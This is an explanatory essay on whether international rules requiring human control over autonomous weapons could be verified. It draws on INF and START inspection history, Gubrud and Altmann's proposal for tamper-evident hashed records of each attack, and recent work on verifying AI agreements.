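A government that keeps people in charge of its weapons still has to worry about whether its rivals do the same. Human Rights Watch (2026) praised a September draft on autonomous weapons, discussed in Geneva, for recognising the need for human control and judgement, including oversight by a "responsible chain of command". Compliance with such wording would be hard to verify.

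The same drone can attack with or without a person's approval, and the difference may be one setting in its software. A command centre's building and computers also look the same whether its officers study each target that the software proposes or the software sends its proposals straight to the weapons. Reading the code would not be enough, because, as Altmann (2024) points out in *Verification Is Possible*, a state could let inspectors examine a weapon's control program and then upload a version that attacks autonomously. Altmann concludes that it is practically impossible to confirm in advance that an uncrewed weapon cannot attack on its own.

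### Counting missiles

Inspectors had an easier task under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. They declared 31 sites in the United States and 133 in the Soviet Union, and inspectors checked each one in the first 90 days of inspections. By May 1991 the Americans had eliminated 846 missiles and the Soviets 1,846. The State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001) lists 851 inspections by the United States and 540 by the Soviet Union and its successors over 13 years.

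The SS-20, which the INF Treaty banned, was the hardest missile to check because it closely resembled the permitted SS-25. Both had been built at the same plant in Votkinsk, and their canisters were similar in size and weight. The SS-20's second stage was 2.87 metres long, and the SS-25's was 3.07 metres. The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections* describes how up to 30 American inspectors watched the plant's exits around the clock but could not go inside. They weighed, measured and scanned any railcar that could hold a banned missile. Eight times a year, they could also look inside an open canister.

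To tell an SS-20 from an SS-25 at missile bases, inspectors used the difference in warheads, since the SS-20 carried three and the SS-25 only one. They measured the neutrons coming through the sealed canister and compared the reading with earlier ones from known missiles. If the readings differed by more than 50%, the Soviets had to open the canister. The inspectors could also choose one canister at random for opening, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*.

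The START treaty of 1991 limited long-range nuclear weapons. The Federation of American Scientists' *START* (1991) lists twelve types of inspection and exhibition. Seven times a year, each side could also ask the other to display its mobile launchers and heavy bombers in the open. Inspectors could not easily see how many warheads a missile carried. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* explains that the 1991 treaty counted every missile of a given type as carrying the largest number of warheads that type had carried in tests. To help check that number, the two governments exchanged the data that missiles transmitted during test flights.

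These methods worked because the limits applied to large objects that took a long time to build or alter. A neutron detector, for example, can distinguish one warhead from three. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) note in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that trained experts could check the measurements against objective standards, and that no comparable test exists for AI. No instrument can show whether an officer or a program will make a future decision to fire.

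Even physical inspections had gaps. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) finds that early safeguards on civilian nuclear plants concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. INF inspections ended in 2001, and in 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* records that the United States gave notice of withdrawal in February 2019.

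### Records of each attack

If nobody can check a weapon's software in advance, inspectors could instead check what happened in each attack. To make this possible, Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, proposed requiring a named operator to choose each target and start each attack, under the authority of a named commander.

The operator's console would record what was on the screen, the operator's hands on the controls and the commands. It would calculate a hash, a short code derived from the recording. Changing even one bit of the recording would produce a different hash, but nobody could reconstruct the recording from the hash. A tamper-proof device would store the hash with the time of the command. Gubrud and Altmann call this device a "glass box" because all parties would know how it worked. A second glass box on the weapon would store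 the time of firing and a hash of the weapon's own data. It would also receive the console's hash over the radio link, as evidence that the two had been in contact.

The state would keep the recordings, and an international organisation would collect only the hashes. Months later the organisation could ask for a recording, calculate its hash again and check that it matched the one collected earlier. Altmann suggests a delay of up to about a year, so that the recordings would no longer affect the fighting. Inspectors could choose attacks at random or investigate suspicious ones, such as those involving a reaction too fast for a person or a swarm that split into more groups than its operators could plausibly direct.

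The hashes would be useless to a spy, but the recordings would show how a crew fought and what its sensors could see. A year's delay would make the tactics less sensitive, but the information about sensors could stay sensitive for much longer, because an army may use the same radar for decades.

Random checks would work best against a state that broke the rule often. Suppose 5% of a state's attacks had no human approval. Inspectors who examined 60 attacks at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one violation. If the share were 1%, their chance would fall to about 45%.

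A matching hash shows that nobody has altered the recording since the attack, but the recording could have been misleading from the start. A state could have an operator press a button whenever the software gave a signal, or use weapons it had never registered. Altmann acknowledges that researchers still need to study cheating systematically.

Cheap drones would also be hard to check. Altmann expects the extra cost to be negligible compared with the cost of developing and maintaining remotely operated weapons. That is plausible for a large aircraft but less so for a drone that costs a few hundred dollars. Ukraine and Russia have fielded more than a million drones. By comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities (Alva Myrdal Centre, 2026). Many small drones also destroy themselves when they attack. Altmann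 proposes that they send their data to the control station just beforehand, but jamming could block the transmission.

### Did a person fire the missile?

Suppose two states have agreed that a person must approve every launch against an aircraft. One state's missile battery then shoots down the other's aircraft, and the state that lost the aircraft suspects that the battery fired automatically. An inspector looks up the hashes and finds that the console issued a command at 14:06:21 and the launcher fired at 14:06:24.

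Suppose an inspector asks for the recording of a missile launch, and its hash matches the one stored earlier. The recording shows that the system reported a threat at 14:05:25 and that the operator pressed the firing control at 14:06:21. If the recording is accurate, a person gave the command before the missile left. If the launcher had fired at 14:06:19, two seconds before the operator pressed the control, the command could not have caused the launch. A missing recording would be harder to interpret, because the state might have hidden it or an enemy might have destroyed the console.

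The two Patriot accidents of 2003 show what such a record could reveal. In the Tornado case, it would have shown a crew deciding to fire within about a minute, so an inspector would have found that they followed the rule. In the F-18 case, it would have shown an officer ordering the launchers to "ready" but no order to fire. The inspector could have established that nobody approved the launch, even though the officer's order triggered it.

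Gubrud and Altmann want a stricter standard, under which commanders must have enough information to judge a target without relying on a machine's assessment or on processed data. The crew that shot down the Tornado would have failed this test, but so would almost any air-defence crew, because a radar track is already processed data. States that rely on air defence would probably not support a rule that strict, while a looser one would let crews approve any target the computer identified.

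They would also allow supervised automatic fire against incoming missiles when people could not react in time, provided the system defended a crewed vehicle or an inhabited place. Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as a missile, so a battery that fired at it automatically might have appeared to qualify for this exemption. The inspector would have to decide whether the computer's mistake was reasonable and whether a person had had time to correct it, and could not determine either from a hash.

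### Examining weapons and watching exercises

A weapon's hardware provides some evidence of whether a person controls it. Gubrud (2014), in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, observes that a vehicle with neither a cockpit nor a link to a remote operator is probably meant to operate autonomously. But a vehicle that has either may still be able to operate without a person. Inspecting hardware is therefore useful for finding weapons that nobody could control, but much less so when someone could control the weapon and does not.

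Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, proposes examining drones that have crashed or been shot down. Flight logs and video might show how a drone behaved. He treats the lack of any means of receiving commands as strong evidence that a drone was autonomous, and the lack of a specialised AI chip as strong evidence that it was not. The second inference is less convincing, because he also notes that hobbyists with basic programming skills have built autonomous paintball turrets. Military drones may encrypt their data or destroy themselves. If a drone does survive, its captor can learn far more than whether a person was in control, without the owner's consent.

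States could instead limit features that outsiders can see. Lamberth and Scharre suggest size, weight and payload, and a treaty could also limit range or numbers. Inspectors could check these limits without learning much about software. They would not discover whether a person controlled the weapons, but the limits would restrict the damage that uncontrolled ones could do. But states would have to give up remotely piloted weapons as well. Altmann thinks a ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles would be the easiest to verify, because inspectors could look for bomb bays and weapon mounts, but around 40 countries already have armed drones and will not give them up soon.

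A treaty could also adapt START's way of counting warheads, and count every weapon of a type as autonomous once its owner had tested one in autonomous mode. States would then have a reason not to run such tests, and without them they could not rely on the weapon. Gubrud and Altmann argue that the most powerful autonomous weapons would need extensive testing, which would be difficult to hide. The rule would not help with a system such as Patriot, whose automatic mode armies have already tested and used.

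Exercises are easier to observe than combat. The Vienna Document, a European agreement on military openness that is still in force, provides for states to observe one another's exercises. Altmann proposes that a treaty on autonomous weapons require states to accept observers and inspections of their bases. Observers could count a drone unit's operators and see what the unit did when its radio links failed. The drawbacks are that a state could stage an exercise for the observers and that they would learn about its tactics. But if Legro is right that armies fight as they have trained, observers would learn more about a unit's likely conduct in war from regular visits than from one inspection of its equipment.

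### Whistleblowers and intelligence

Governments could also learn about violations from people who had taken part. Gubrud and Altmann want national laws to require soldiers and citizens to report violations and refuse to take part in them. Such reports would expose few secrets if the law let people report only violations, but an armed force might still treat a report to a foreign body as treason.

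Secret programmes that involve many people are easier to uncover, though the Soviet biological weapons programme stayed largely hidden for years despite its size. Far fewer people might know that a missile crew planned to use its system's automatic mode in a war.

Spies and satellites are more likely to find a new weapon than a changed setting on an existing one. Kallenborn notes that an army must fit autonomous weapons into its training, organisation and doctrine, which leaves traces, and that other states might intercept orders to use them. Such evidence can be hard to use in public, because a government that intercepted an order might have to reveal how it did so to be believed.

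### What data-centre monitoring could add

Most recent technical work on verifying AI concerns large data centres. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six largely independent layers of verification for activities that use thousands of AI chips over several months. They think each layer could verify compliance by itself if states fully developed it, but many of the technologies did not exist or had not been seriously tested when they wrote.

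They did not design the layers for weapons, but some of their remarks on small-scale AI help show which layers might apply to military decision systems.

| Layer | How it works | Possible use for military decision systems |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips keep traces of what they run | Might track a large model, if armed forces accepted monitored chips |
| Network taps | Devices check data passing between chips against declared uses | Might track a large model, if armed forces accepted the devices |
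| Analog sensors | Power meters and other sensors help to estimate total computing | Data centres only, since a small system could hide in the margin of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Any system, but unreliable if few people know about it |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Any system, but unreliable if few people know about it |
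| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, hacking and intercepted signals | Any system, but others may be unable to check the findings |

Even the chip features and network taps would not show whether an officer had thought about a recommendation before accepting it. They would work better for checking a rule about which software armed forces may use, such as a ban on language models in nuclear planning. But each state would then have to allow a rival's monitoring devices, or jointly approved ones, into some of its most secret networks.

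These methods could miss a lot of military AI, even under a proposal meant to stop the development of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) would prohibit anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a powerful type of AI chip, outside monitored facilities. This limit is very strict for an AI company, but a drone needs only a small onboard computer, and a command post could run a modest targeting model on fewer than 16 H100s.

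In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion about weapons. They judge that states could not yet verify rules on computing in data centres but could after five years of serious effort. For AI-enabled weapons, they rate verifiability as "very limited" now and only "limited" after the same effort. They assumed that armed forces would use AI for secret purposes and that treaties might have to cover those uses. This assumption is realistic for weapons, though it makes their estimate pessimistic for AI in general.

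### Restraint without inspectors

States can also follow a rule that nobody checks, as the Cold War powers did when they kept people in the nuclear launch process. Such a rule is stable as long as both governments fear an accident with their own weapons, but neither gets much warning if the other decides to abandon it.

A government could try to reassure its rivals by taking steps that would be hard to fake. *Demonstrating Restraint*, by Patell and Guest, describes several. One is "tying hands", which means making a promise that would have serious consequences if broken, such as punishment by voters or allies. Another is what Patell and Guest call a "foreclosure guarantee", an action that makes the promise difficult or impossible to break later.

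Patell and Guest identify two problems with costly signals. If a state becomes much more powerful, the gains from breaking its promise may outweigh a loss that once seemed large. Its intentions may also change, because new leaders take office or existing leaders change their aims. They also doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary if doing so seemed to benefit the country.

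Their argument concerns the use of powerful AI rather than delegation, but similar steps could support human control. A law that forbids automatic launch ties a government's hands, because its leaders would have to repeal or break it. A launcher that could not fire until someone closed a physical switch would come closer to a foreclosure guarantee, because rebuilding thousands of launchers would take longer than changing their software. But this would bring back some of the need for inspections, because a rival would have to examine the launchers to know that the switches were real.

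Confidence-building measures are less demanding. Fujimoto and Benz explain that these measures aim to reduce risk through openness and cooperation instead of agreed limits. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. In 1971 they agreed to notify each other of accidental or unauthorised incidents that could lead to a nuclear explosion, and in 1972 they agreed on rules to prevent dangerous encounters between their navies.

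States could similarly promise to report when an automated weapon fired by mistake. A state that had attacked on purpose could falsely report a malfunction, so its rival would need a reason to believe the report. Altmann suggests that secure recordings could help even before any treaty exists. A trusted intermediary would hold the hashes and confirm that a recording was authentic. A government whose battery had shot down a foreign aircraft could then quickly release evidence that it had not ordered the attack. This would help after a single incident, but not if automated forces on both sides were already exchanging fire faster than leaders could talk.

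### Whether unverified limits last

Sceptics argue that a limit nobody can verify will fail when it matters most. *AI Verification* (2021) cites Paul Nitze, a former US deputy defence secretary, who said verification must reveal any militarily significant violation early enough for the other side to respond and deny the violator the benefit. Recordings that inspectors examine months later could meet this standard in a long drone war but not in a surprise attack.

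Better technology might not satisfy the sceptics. Daley describes how attempts to verify limits on AI could undermine themselves. If a state restricts inspectors' access for fear of spying, doubts about its compliance grow, and opponents of the agreement demand more access, which increases the state's fear. Improved analysis can help inspectors find violations, but it also lets them infer more secrets from the same data, including data they collected years earlier. Daley recommends that states test monitoring methods together before they negotiate. Scientists did this for the nuclear test ban, but their work took two decades.

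The record of past agreements gives sceptics some support. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Tefera, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) examined 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40% had no oversight. States concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. Tefera and colleagues argue that, without enforcement, nothing slows an agreement's collapse when trust declines. Their count does not establish this, because it covers how states designed the agreements, not how long they kept them.

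Some unverified rules have lasted. Gubrud and Altmann point to the bans on blinding lasers, on expanding bullets and on weapons whose fragments do not show up on X-rays. States regularly respect all three without any formal means of checking. But armies had good substitutes for these weapons, so they gave up little by complying. The Moscow Treaty of 2002, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, is a less convincing example. It had no verification measures, as the Union of Concerned Scientists notes, but inspections under START continued until December 2009.

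An unverified rule is therefore more likely to last for nuclear launch than for battlefield targeting. Most nuclear powers would gain little from automating launch. Armies would gain much more from automating targeting, and most of the people killed by mistakes would be on the other side.
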